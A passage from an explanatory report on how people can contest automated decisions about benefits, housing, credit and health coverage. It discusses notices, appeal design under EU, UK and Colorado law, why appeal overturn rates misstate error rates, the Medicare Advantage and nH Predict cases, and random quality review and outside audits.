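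A test version would help Price only indirectly. She could remove the other adult from her case and see the result change, but she would first have to learn that the agency had put him there. Testing is more useful against scores like Maria's, where the facts on file are all correct and the problem is how the model uses them.

### Do reasons help people cheat?

Agencies often object that detailed reasons help people manipulate the system. Huang and Grote accept that people who understand a model can adjust their details to suit it, and note that this is easier for those who are already privileged. The risk depends on what the agency reveals.

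Price's notice would help a cheat very little, because a claimant can't alter the bank's record and the household rule is already public. Announcing that the agency reviews every rent increase above £200 would help more, because a landlord and tenant could then report one of £199. An agency can therefore keep its method of selecting claims for checking confidential, as the IRS does with tax returns, and still explain fully why it refused a claim. It can do this only if the officer decided on other evidence, because a score that counted against the claimant is one of the reasons for the refusal and belongs in the notice.

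A list of acceptable evidence carries more risk, because a dishonest claimant could forge a tenancy agreement. The agency can limit that risk by confirming the document with the council or the landlord. Without the list, honest claimants have to guess what evidence to send. Reasons can also prompt honest changes. For example, a borrower who pays off a debt to reach a lender's threshold has become a safer customer.

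Test access is harder to defend. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to map a model, and that American investigators have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 despite similar worries. A 50-query limit may well protect a model that combines hundreds of facts, but it won't hide a single cut-off. Someone who halves the range with each query needs only 17 queries to find an income threshold between £0 and £100,000 to the nearest pound. Claimants could also pool their queries. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives test fraud-detection systems, which seems a sensible restriction for a benefit agency.

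Occasionally, making a detail public would ruin a control. The agency could show the detail to an independent body, much as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets, and that body could check it on the claimant's behalf. But the body would not know that 14 Mill Road contains several flats, and Price would have no chance to say so. If an agency cannot tell a claimant about a piece of evidence, it should not refuse her claim because of it.

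## How an appeal route is designed

Joan Price has until 10 July 2026 to ask the agency to reconsider its refusal. An appeal is an affected person's request that someone able to change a decision look at it again. Price can tell from her notice what to argue. She may still lose if she can't wait for an answer, or if the officer who hears her appeal can only confirm that the matching program ran as intended.

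### Who may appeal, and against what

Price could object to the data, because the bank record leaves out a flat number. She could object to the match or score, which can be wrong even when the data are right. She might think the household rule is unfair, for example because it would count a lodger's wages as hers. Or she might accept all of these and argue that the outcome was wrong because the officer overlooked an exception. An appeal officer can usually deal with everything except the rule, which only a court or the legislature may be able to change. The agency should tell claimants which objections the appeal officer can act on and where to take the others.

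Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to have a person at the organisation intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. These rights apply to solely automated decisions that an organisation may take because of a contract or the person's explicit consent. Where a law authorises the automation instead, that law must provide the safeguards. The European Commission's pending proposal to amend Article 22 would rewrite its first two paragraphs, on when organisations may automate decisions, but leave these three rights unchanged. If organisations automated more decisions as a result, more people would depend on these rights.

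The UK's Article 22C adds a right to information about the decision and applies to every significant, solely automated decision. The ICO's draft guidance treats making representations, obtaining human intervention and contesting the decision as separate questions, so an organisation that provided only an email address for complaints would struggle to show that it had dealt with all three. Neither law helps Price much, because an officer decided her claim. She would have to show that the officer's involvement was not meaningful, or rely on the ordinary appeal rules for benefits.

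Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, can apply even when a person makes the decision. It covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services if an automated output "materially influences" them. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the company must describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law does not require companies to correct scores, predictions or opinions, but a person can argue that a company should not have relied on one.

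Colorado's Department of Law published draft rules in August 2026, revised them in October and adopted rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The adopted rules become final 20 days after publication.

| | EU: GDPR Article 22(3) | UK: Article 22C | Colorado: the law and the August draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
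| Decisions covered | Solely automated | Solely automated | Materially influenced by an automated output |
| Time to answer an appeal | One month, or up to three in difficult cases | None set in the article | 45 days |
| Pause during the appeal | Not required | Not required | "Where possible" |
| Who hears the appeal | A person | A person | A trained person who did not make the decision, "whenever feasible" |
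| Outside route | Data protection authority or court | ICO or court | Attorney general only |

Colorado's law excludes fraud prevention and content moderation, so it would probably not help someone whose social media account was suspended over a post. The department also says the law does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), even though public benefits are among the fields it covers. On that reading, a Colorado counterpart of Price's agency would have no duty under this law to hear her appeal.

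Businesses objected to the October draft's test for which cases qualify, under which a score is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matched it. A tool that scores candidates for promotion would meet this test even if the manager also interviewed everyone and read their files, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that the test confuses correlation with causation because it doesn't distinguish a manager who independently agrees with the tool from one who copies it.

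That is true, but a rejected employee cannot find out which kind of manager she had. The employer can find out, and can rebut the presumption by showing that the manager analysed the original evidence and had the authority to disagree. A more awkward problem is that an employer may avoid the presumption by hiding the score from the manager, which is otherwise a good way to protect the manager's judgement. An employee could then lose her right to a review even if the manager made a mistake.

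California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover fewer systems but give people more rights. They apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Businesses must then let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person with authority to overturn it, with exceptions for some tools used in hiring and admissions.

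### Deadlines, cost and help

A deadline for appealing lets an agency close its files, but it also shuts out people who were in hospital or never received the notice. The agency should count the deadline from the day the notice arrives and accept a late appeal if there is a good reason for the delay.

The organisation needs a deadline too. In Colorado, a company may take 30 days to send the notice and, under both drafts, 45 days to complete a review. Someone who appeals on the day the notice arrives could wait 75 days in total. A tenant who had lost help with a rent of £840 a month would owe about £2,070 by then. An agency can shorten the wait by sorting appeals as they come in. Comparing two addresses takes minutes, so Price shouldn't have to queue behind people with complicated business accounts.

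Even a small fee can make a strong appeal not worth making. If a claimant has a 90% chance of recovering £30, the appeal is worth £27 to her on average. A £20 fee would leave her £7 for an afternoon's work. The same fee would hardly matter to someone disputing a £10,000 repayment, so a flat fee mostly discourages people with small claims, however strong their cases are.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026) requires the notice to link directly to the instructions and give a postal address or a free phone number. A company may not charge people for proving their identity, so if it wants a notarised statement, it must pay for the notary. It may not make anyone open a new account to appeal, but it may require them to use an existing one. This could block a customer whose account the company has just closed, unless she can appeal another way.

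Some people also need help to make their case. An officer could take Price's appeal by phone, write down her objection and read it back to her. A claimant should also be able to authorise a relative or adviser to appeal on her behalf.

### Whether the decision waits for the appeal

Britain's Child Benefit checks show how little an appeal can do if payments stop first. HMRC suspended payments at the start of all 23,794 enquiries, but eventually confirmed only 38% of the claimants as ineligible. A parent who won an appeal had already gone without the money. Child Benefit for an eldest child was £26.05 a week in 2025–26, so an eight-week suspension would have left a one-child family about £208 short. If the law allows appeals only against final decisions, the family can't appeal during the suspension. A suspension therefore needs its own quick appeal. Better still, HMRC could have kept paying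 while it asked for evidence, as the invented agency promises to do in its random checks.

An agency can work out roughly when it should pay during an appeal. Let *p* be the share of its adverse findings that are right. *H* is the harm to an entitled claimant of going without the money, and *L* is the money the agency permanently loses by paying someone who was not entitled. Paying does less harm on average if:

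(1 − *p*) × *H* > *p* × *L*

If the invented agency uses two blind readers whose mistakes are independent, 84% of its adverse findings are right, and it should pay during appeals if *H* is more than about 5.2 times *L*. If misleading records cause half of the first reader's mistakes, only 48% of the findings are right, and the agency should pay even if *H* is slightly smaller than *L*. Recovering some of the overpaid money later would reduce *L* and strengthen the case for paying.

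This assumes that the people who appeal are typical of everyone the agency ruled against. If people with good cases are more likely to appeal, the agency has even more reason to pay. But guaranteed payments would give people who expect to lose a reason to appeal and drag out the process. Deciding simple appeals quickly limits this problem without making entitled claimants wait for their money.

Pausing a decision does not help someone who was not already receiving anything. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would pause an adverse outcome "where possible" while a company corrects data and while someone reviews the decision. A landlord who has decided not to renew a lease can let the tenant stay for another 45 days, but an employer may not be able to keep a vacancy open that long. Price had no payments to continue, so to help her, the agency would have to make a provisional payment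 or move her appeal to the front of the queue.

### Who has to prove what

HMRC's process put most of the burden of proof on families. The Belfast parent had to prove that she still lived in the UK, and she would have lost the benefit if she had not replied. Under Colorado's August draft, the company would sometimes carry the burden. If it got data from somewhere other than the consumer and had no documents to support it, her statement that the data was wrong would be enough. If it needed documents from her, it would have to explain why. Once it had corrected the data, she could ask it to make the decision again and send her the result. Price's agency has a document, the bank record, so her word alone would not settle the matter under this rule. But the missing flat number gives the agency a reason to ask the council about her address before asking her for more evidence.

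A company that wants to refuse a review must also prove that the review would not be "commercially reasonable". The National Law Review reports that the adopted rules require specific evidence of this. Both drafts list relevant factors, including how serious and reversible the harm is, how much the review would cost and how large the company is. They presume that a review is reasonable if the decision causes a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The company can rebut this by showing that a review is impossible or could not change the outcome. However, it may be hard to know what a review would change without doing one.

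Lesser harms leave more room for argument. The August draft's section on notices gives the example of an employer that uses a tool to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If a third of the 77 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took an hour, the employer would need about 26 hours. That is reasonable for a large company but may not be for a shop with five employees. A successful appeal also needs a remedy. If the job has already gone to one of the ten people interviewed, the employer may be able to offer only a place in the next round.

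### The person who decides the appeal

An ordinary reviewer can work without the system's output, but an appeal officer needs to see it because it may be the source of the error. Nobody could find Price's missing flat number without seeing the match. Colorado's law therefore requires the person doing the review to have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it. That person must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". Like an ordinary reviewer, Price's appeal officer could guard against anchoring by recording a provisional view before opening any score or the first officer's conclusion.

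The reviewer's independence is harder to arrange. Under the August draft, the reviewer should not have made the original decision or work under whoever did, "whenever feasible". Managers may not steer the result or punish the reviewer for it. A small company may have nobody who qualifies. According to Mondaq, the October draft allows outside reviewers if the contract prevents the company from influencing individual decisions. But an outside firm needs the company to renew its contract, so it may hesitate to reverse many decisions.

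The officer's powers have to match the kind of mistake. The August draft gives three examples:

- A landlord refuses to renew a lease because a tenant's record shows breaches of her rental agreement. She has proof that an investigation cleared her of some of them. Rerunning the system would not help, because it never had this information, so a person has to consider her evidence.
- Another tenant's record is correct and shows no breaches and no late rent, yet the system rates her as unlikely to pay. This suggests a malfunction. The landlord should examine the system and repeat the decision, or have a person decide afresh if it can't fix the fault.
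- A shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that her credit score was below the cut-off, and need not look any further.

The last example is hard to reconcile with the law's requirement to consider primary evidence. A customer whose score is low because of a debt she repaid last month would learn only that the software had applied the cut-off correctly. An appeal officer should be able to ask whether the cut-off makes sense in her case.

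Crenshaw objects that the October draft is too prescriptive. He argues that the law requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, but he leaves out much of the law's definition, including the duty to consider evidence and the ban on defaulting to the output. His stronger complaint is that the department has published no figures for the cost to businesses. Without those figures, nobody can say how many reviews a typical company would have to carry out or whether it could afford them.

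According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), participants at a public hearing on 26 October also disagreed about how to recognise a meaningful review, including whether to judge it by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome. The August draft counts a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. But a careful review of a sound decision will leave it unchanged, and a company could reverse a few cases that matter little to it in order to look good.

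Records of the work are better evidence. The August draft would make companies keep the reviewer's identity and training, the times at which the review took place, the evidence available and a written justification. The person who appealed must receive reasons that deal with her evidence, and a general description of how the system works is not enough. Price's answer might read:

> We have changed our decision and will pay your claim from 3 June 2026. The bank account we matched with your claim belongs to someone in another flat. An officer who had no part in the refusal compared the bank record with your council tax bill, which shows the discount for people who live alone. We have corrected the match so that it will not affect your next claim.

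If the officer had rejected the appeal, the letter would have needed to explain why the council tax bill was not enough and where Price could go next. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the October draft by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, gives a similar example from employment. An applicant can do little if she is told only that an employer considered her "employment information", but if she learns that it counted four months of relevant experience when it required twelve, she can dispute the count, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

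### A route outside the organisation

An appeal officer inside the agency follows the same guidance as the colleague who refused the claim. If that guidance is legally wrong, the officer will probably repeat the mistake. British benefit claimants can take such a dispute to an independent tribunal, which decides the individual case. A data protection authority can order an organisation to follow the rules, but it won't normally decide whether someone is entitled to a benefit.

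Colorado's law gives individuals no right to sue. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general usually has to give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the violation before taking action. A tenant who gets a careless review can complain, but the law provides no outside body to decide whether she should keep her home.

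Even that enforcement may not begin on time. In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law on grounds including free speech. The US Justice Department moved to join the case, and the court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. The legislature replaced the law in May, but the lawsuit continued. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the new rules are adopted, until 17 December, to ask the court to block the new law. The attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The right to human review may therefore take effect in Colorado on 1 January before anyone can enforce it.

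Users can appeal some decisions by online platforms to outside bodies. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge, about decisions such as account suspensions. They can also go to a certified dispute settlement body, but its decisions do not bind the platform. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board that can overrule its decisions on individual posts. The Board chooses its cases and takes only a small share of those users send, so it is mainly useful for exposing faults that affect many people. A user who needs her account back within a week has to rely on Meta's own appeals process.

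### AI on both sides of an appeal

An agency with a backlog may want an AI system to decide appeals, but the system may repeat the original mistakes. Suppose the two-reader agency, with its misleading records, makes 502 adverse findings, 259 of them against people with correct claims. Misleading records caused 235 of those mistakes, and ordinary misjudgements caused the other 24. If everyone appealed, a system that corrected 95% of the misjudgements but relied on the misleading records would help 23 of the people with correct claims and reject the appeals of the other 236.

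A human officer who read only the same records would do no better, but an officer can also phone the council or hear Price mention that the building has several flats. An AI system that could read her council tax bill might also notice the mistake, and could answer her within minutes. An agency could reasonably let such a system grant simple appeals and pass the rest to an officer, because a mistaken approval costs the agency money but does not leave a claimant without money for rent. The agency would have to check a random share of the approvals for forged documents.

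The Colorado drafts are stricter. The August version bars automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review at all. The October version still bars it from performing the review, but allows other tools that only summarise, organise, translate or draft. This relaxation is sensible, but a summary can still mislead. If it gave Price's address as "14 Mill Road", an officer who read only the summary would not see the mistake. Officers should open the original documents whenever an appeal disputes a fact in them.

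AI also makes appeals much easier to write. If a fifth of the 502 people appealed and each case took 45 minutes, the agency would need about 75 hours. If four-fifths appealed because a chatbot could draft the letter, it would need about 300. Some of the extra appeals would come from people who had been wrongly refused and would otherwise have given up, so an increase does not necessarily mean people are abusing the process. But officers would also have to read long letters full of irrelevant arguments and perhaps citations of legal rulings that do not exist.

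Charging a fee would reduce the number of letters, but it would also deter the claimants who most need the money. A short form would work better. Colorado's August draft requires that people be able to explain why they want a review, identify the information they dispute and attach evidence. An agency could put those questions first and have officers start with the answers. Price would need to submit one sentence and a council tax bill, and it wouldn't matter whether she or a chatbot had written the sentence.

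## What appeals reveal about error and what they miss

Joan Price won her appeal, so the agency can add her case to its overturn rate, the share of appeals that change the original decision. This rate is easy to produce, but it covers only decisions that were appealed, even though people often quote it as an error rate.

Suppose the invented agency's reviewers have improved and now penalise 500 of the 5,000 people its model flagged. Of these, 270 had wrong claims and 230 had correct ones, so 230 people were penalised wrongly. Only 50 people appeal, 40 of them win, and the appeal officers get every case right. The other 190 people who were penalised wrongly never appeal. The overturn rate is 80% (40 out of 50), while the true error rate is 46% (230 out of 500).

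If an agency makes 500 decisions and learns from 50 appeals that 40 were wrong and ten were right, it still can't work out its overall error rate. If the 450 unappealed decisions were all right, the rate would be 8%, and if they were all wrong, it would be 98%.

The overturn rate also changes when the only difference is who appeals. In each row of the table, the agency has made the same 500 decisions, 230 of them wrong.

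| Wronged people who appeal | Other people who appeal | Overturn rate | Wronged people who never appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 80% | 190 |
| 10 | 40 | 20% | 220 |
| 200 | 200 | 50% | 30 |

A manager who wanted a low overturn rate would prefer the second row, in which the agency corrects the fewest mistakes. The third row might describe what happens if chatbots make appeals easy to write. The overturn rate would fall from 80% to 50%, even though five times as many wronged people would get their money.

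A claimant may win an appeal with a document that the first officer could not have seen, so a reversal does not always mean that the officer was careless. An agency that records why each appeal succeeded can at least distinguish reversals based on new evidence from those caused by misread files.

### Re-examining decisions nobody appealed

To find out about the other 450 decisions, the agency has to look at some of them. It draws 200 by lot and gives each a fresh examination. Since 190 of the 450 are wrong (42%), it should find about 84 errors. The estimate for all 500 decisions is then:

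40 + 450 × 84/200 = 229 wrong decisions, or about 46%

The margin of error is about 23 decisions either way, so the error rate is probably between 41% and 50%, a much narrower range than 8% to 98%.

As with appeals, officers who only reread the file can miss errors caused by misleading records. If such records caused half of the 190 errors, these officers would find about 42 instead of 84, and the agency would estimate its error rate at 27%.

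The agency can pay the 84 people straight away. It also has strong reason to review the remaining 250 decisions, which include about 106 more mistakes. Reviewing them would take about 188 hours, at 45 minutes each.

Appeals also miss payments that should not have been made, because the people who receive them do not appeal. The reviewers cleared 4,500 flagged claims, 30 of them wrongly. Only a sample that includes decisions in the claimant's favour can find these errors.

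### Refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers

The best-known real figures come from American health insurance. Medicare is the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers' versions of it. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per patient, so the insurer can gain by refusing expensive care. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before some treatments.

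KFF, a health policy research organisation, published the latest full-year figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those, or roughly 380,000 of 470,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so. KFF cautions that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document, though the patient may still have had to wait for care.

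A random re-examination of earlier refusals suggests that the people who appealed were far from typical. If they had been typical, about 2.9 million of the unappealed refusals would also have been wrong. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, drew a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Billing experts and doctors examined 247 of them and estimated that 13.3% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a margin from 8.9% to 19.3%. The same office had earlier found that insurers overturned about 75% of the refusals that people appealed in 2014–2016. The two figures cover different years, and the earlier one includes disputes over payment, but those differences are unlikely to explain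 such a wide gap.

In one of the sampled cases, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such limit, and the doctors judged that the patient could not walk safely with a cane alone.

The 13.3% may be too low, because the inspectors accepted a refusal if the first doctor thought the treatment unnecessary, but required a panel of three to agree if that doctor thought it necessary. It may also be too high, because Medicare's guidance did not make clear when insurers could add their own criteria, so some of the refusals that the inspectors counted may have been permissible.

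The overturn rate overstated how often the insurers were wrong, but the inspectors projected that 13% of refusals still meant about 1,630 wrongful refusals in that week alone. The insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these within three months, so most of the patients were still without approval.

Overturn rates also vary widely, which a single national figure hides. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed ones, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The reversal rate was 97% for appealed refusals by naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of all the requests. But insurers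 reversed only 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association.

Based on the nursing-facility figures, between 17% and 99% of refusals were wrong, if every appeal was decided correctly. The inspectors are right that a 95% overturn rate casts doubt on the unappealed refusals. Someone would have to repeat the 2019 exercise on nursing-facility requests to find out how many were wrong.

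### The nH Predict lawsuit

NaviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. In November 2023, patients and their families sued in federal court in Minnesota over NaviHealth's nH Predict software. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, they allege that the software compares a patient with a database of six million others to estimate how long the patient should need care, and that this estimate determines when the insurer stops paying. They also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the software's predictions.

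The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. The insurer decided that he could go home, though the complaint says a physical therapist's notes still described his muscles as paralysed and weak. The insurer rejected his appeal. He stayed in the facility for about another year, until he died, and his family paid about $150,000 for it.

The complaint gives the software a widely repeated 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* points out that this is the share of challenged refusals that the insurer reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980, so the software's overall error rate could be 90% or far lower.

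The inspectors' 97% can't fill the gap either, because it concerns requests to enter a nursing facility, whereas Lokken's case is about ending payment for a patient already in one. People may also appeal the two kinds of refusal at very different rates, which could explain why the complaint's 0.2% is so far below the inspectors' 18%.

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth accuse it of granting any appeal that reaches the late stages so that nobody completes the process, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). The company had asked the judge to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had not finished their appeals. If the allegation is true, the overturn rate is even harder to interpret, because some reversals reflect the company's legal strategy and reveal little about whether the original refusals were wrong.

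UnitedHealth denies the allegations. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the company says that medical directors make its coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that its staff use the naviHealth tool to suggest what care patients will need and to help families plan. The plaintiffs have to show that the tool did more than this. A US Senate investigation found that the company's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the allegations, but a change in company policy at the same time could also have caused it.

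In February 2025 the judge ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company's AI review board oversaw it, and how managers evaluated the staff who recommended care. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how staff used the predictions without being able to test their accuracy.

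No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In September 2026 the company won permission to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change rates filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may have changed, because the court asked both sides in September to propose new ones.

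### Who does not appeal, and why

There is less research on people who stay silent than on people who appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users about platforms' decisions to remove content. Of these, 245 had chosen not to appeal, some because they did not know how and others because they did not expect an answer. Among the 230 who did appeal, some said the platform told them they could but gave no instructions, and others never got a reply. The survey can't show how common each reason for not appealing would be among people who have lost a benefit or medical care, who have much more at stake.

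Several barriers can together keep most wronged people from appealing. Suppose half of the 230 people the invented agency wronged understand how to appeal, half of those expect a fair hearing, and 70% of those who do have the time. Then about 40 people, or 17.5%, appeal. If a clearer letter helped everyone understand the process, the number would double to about 80, but about 150 people would still not appeal.

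Money and professional help probably also affect which refusals are appealed. The original, government-run Medicare also requires prior authorisation for a few services. KFF reports that in 2022, 19.6% of refusals for non-emergency ambulance transport were appealed, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. For certain medical equipment, only 1.5% of refusals were appealed, but 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. A company with many ambulance trips at stake may pursue even doubtful cases, while few people will appeal over a cheap item unless their case is strong. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. They also suggest that a service with few appeals may still have many mistaken refusals.

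The invented agency's sample has given it a list of 84 people it wronged who did not appeal. It could ask them why, and compare their age, language and health with those of the 40 who won their appeals. If most of the 84 never opened the letter, a phone call would help them much more than a longer deadline.

### Quality control or a hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. According to *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, the premise was that court-like rights for individuals would make agencies' decisions more accurate. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw questioned that premise in a 1974 article on the management side of due process. He argued that few welfare claimants appeal and that those who do are not a representative sample, so hearings leave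 most mistakes uncorrected. A successful appeal also corrects one file without necessarily fixing the cause of the mistake. Mashaw thought due process should require agencies to check samples of their decisions, trace the errors to their causes and fix those causes.

The invented agency's appeals corrected 40 of 230 mistakes, which supports his point about accuracy. If the sample shows that many of the other 190 came from addresses without flat numbers, one change to the matching program could prevent dozens of wrongful refusals the following year, including refusals of people who would never have appealed.

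But Price wants her rent paid, not a lower error rate, and a quality-control programme might never pick her case. An appeal lets her start a review herself, present her own evidence to someone who must answer it, and get the decision changed. Even claimants who lose have reason to value this, because an agency that takes away someone's income owes that person a chance to speak.

An appeal also gives claimants a check that the agency doesn't control. Officials who run a quality programme decide what counts as an error, and they may define it leniently. *The New Due Process* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, 2027), a forthcoming article about civil courts, adopts Mashaw's managerial view but keeps the individual protections alongside it. That combination seems right for benefits too, since appeals and quality programmes each reach people the other misses.

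### Random checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, ran the kind of programme Mashaw recommended. It randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions and sent them to a team of full-time lawyers. If the team found a legal error, it wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board aimed to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that were not upheld on further appeal.

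Because a lottery chose which drafts were reviewed, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike on average, so a difference in their later outcomes would show the effect of the review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won. The estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain this result.

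Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme probably failed because of its design. The reviews were supposed to correct errors, but they also produced the Board's official accuracy figure, which fell with each error the team recorded. Correcting errors therefore conflicted with reporting high accuracy. The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, when it raised its output by 62% to 85,288 decisions. David Ames, one of the researchers, called the figure "essentially arbitrary" in a Stanford release carried by Medical Xpress as *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019). Even if the figure were correct, about 5,100 of that year's decisions would have been faulty.

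If judges wrote every draft more carefully because any draft might be selected for review, reviewed and unreviewed cases would both improve, and the improvement would not show up in the study's comparison of the two. The result also does not refute Mashaw, because he wanted agencies to remove the causes of errors, while the memos dealt with one draft at a time. GAO later found that the Board still checked a random sample of drafts each month but had not fully assessed the causes of its most common errors.

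An agency can avoid the Board's conflict of aims by having different groups correct errors and measure them. One team would correct mistakes, look for their causes, and get credit for each mistake it found. An outside body would estimate the error rate from its own sample, using a definition of error that the agency didn't write.

### Sampling decisions without targeting the official

Managers will be tempted to use a sample of decisions to assess the work of the people who made them. Section 404.969 of the US Social Security Administration's regulations limits this for disability judges. The agency's Appeals Council may decide to review a judge's decision within 60 days, even if nobody has appealed. Staff can find cases by random sampling, or by selective sampling, which looks for issues or patterns of facts that make errors more likely. They may sample approvals as well as refusals, but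 they may not choose cases by the identity of the judge or the office that issued the decision.

Before the rule existed, in the early 1980s, the agency singled out judges who approved unusually many claims. A federal court criticised this in 1984 because judges could reasonably feel under pressure to approve fewer. Targeting people by name can therefore change their decisions before anyone has found a mistake. It also distorts error counts. If every officer is wrong in 42% of cases, and a manager examines 100 files from one officer and 20 from each of the others, the manager will record about 42 errors for the first officer and about eight for each of the others.

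The ban may make an agency slow to notice a judge who really is much worse than the others. Social Security has partly dealt with this through separate reviews that can focus on a particular judge after the judge's decisions have taken effect. Those reviews can lead to training but do not change the outcome for the claimant.

Even a properly random sample can be a poor guide to one officer's accuracy. Suppose ten equally careful officers made the invented agency's decisions, and the re-examination covered 20 decisions from each. If all ten had an error rate of 42%, luck alone would typically give the worst of them about 12 errors and the best about five. A manager would see error rates of 60% and 25% and might discipline one officer and promote the other.

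The agency would need about 117 decisions from each officer to distinguish a true error rate of 60% from one of 42% with reasonable confidence, but each made only 50 that year. Officers also handle different work. One who deals mostly with blocks of flats will see more misleading addresses than one who deals with detached houses. Selective sampling makes this worse because it draws more files from officers who handle difficult cases.

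An officer's sampled error rate, like a claimant's score, can justify a closer look but not a penalty. The agency should compare the officer with colleagues who handle similar claims, and have the apparent mistakes checked by someone who doesn't know whose files they are. The officer should then see those files and have a chance to explain them before the agency decides whether the problem is the officer, the guidance or the records.

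## Outside audits and the repair of past decisions

If the errors come from the records or the matching program, retraining one officer will change little. The invented agency's own staff may miss the problem because they wrote the guidance and rely on the same records. Outsiders may find it through a system audit, but this will help people already harmed only if the agency then corrects its past decisions.

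### What an auditor needs

Auditors have to know that a system exists before they can examine it. In Computer Weekly's *Accountability in algorithmic injustice*, Martha Dark of the legal charity Foxglove says she sometimes has to speak to five or six people at a council before finding one who knows which algorithm it uses. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare their own AI tools. The city says its latest list of these tools has a record number of entries, but an agency could still have left one out.

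How much auditors can discover depends on what the agency lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit cases and see the results. White-box access lets them inspect the system's internal workings, and outside-the-box access gives them background such as design documents and training data. To audit decisions about people, auditors also need case files and conversations with staff.

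| What the auditor gets | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Whether changing one fact changes the result | Why it changes, or faults that nobody thought to test |
| The code and settings | Whether the program follows the legal rules | Whether the data going in are right |
| Design documents and past tests | What the builders intended and which faults they knew about | Whether the running system matches the documents |
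| Scores for everyone | Which groups the system flags most | Whether the flags are right |
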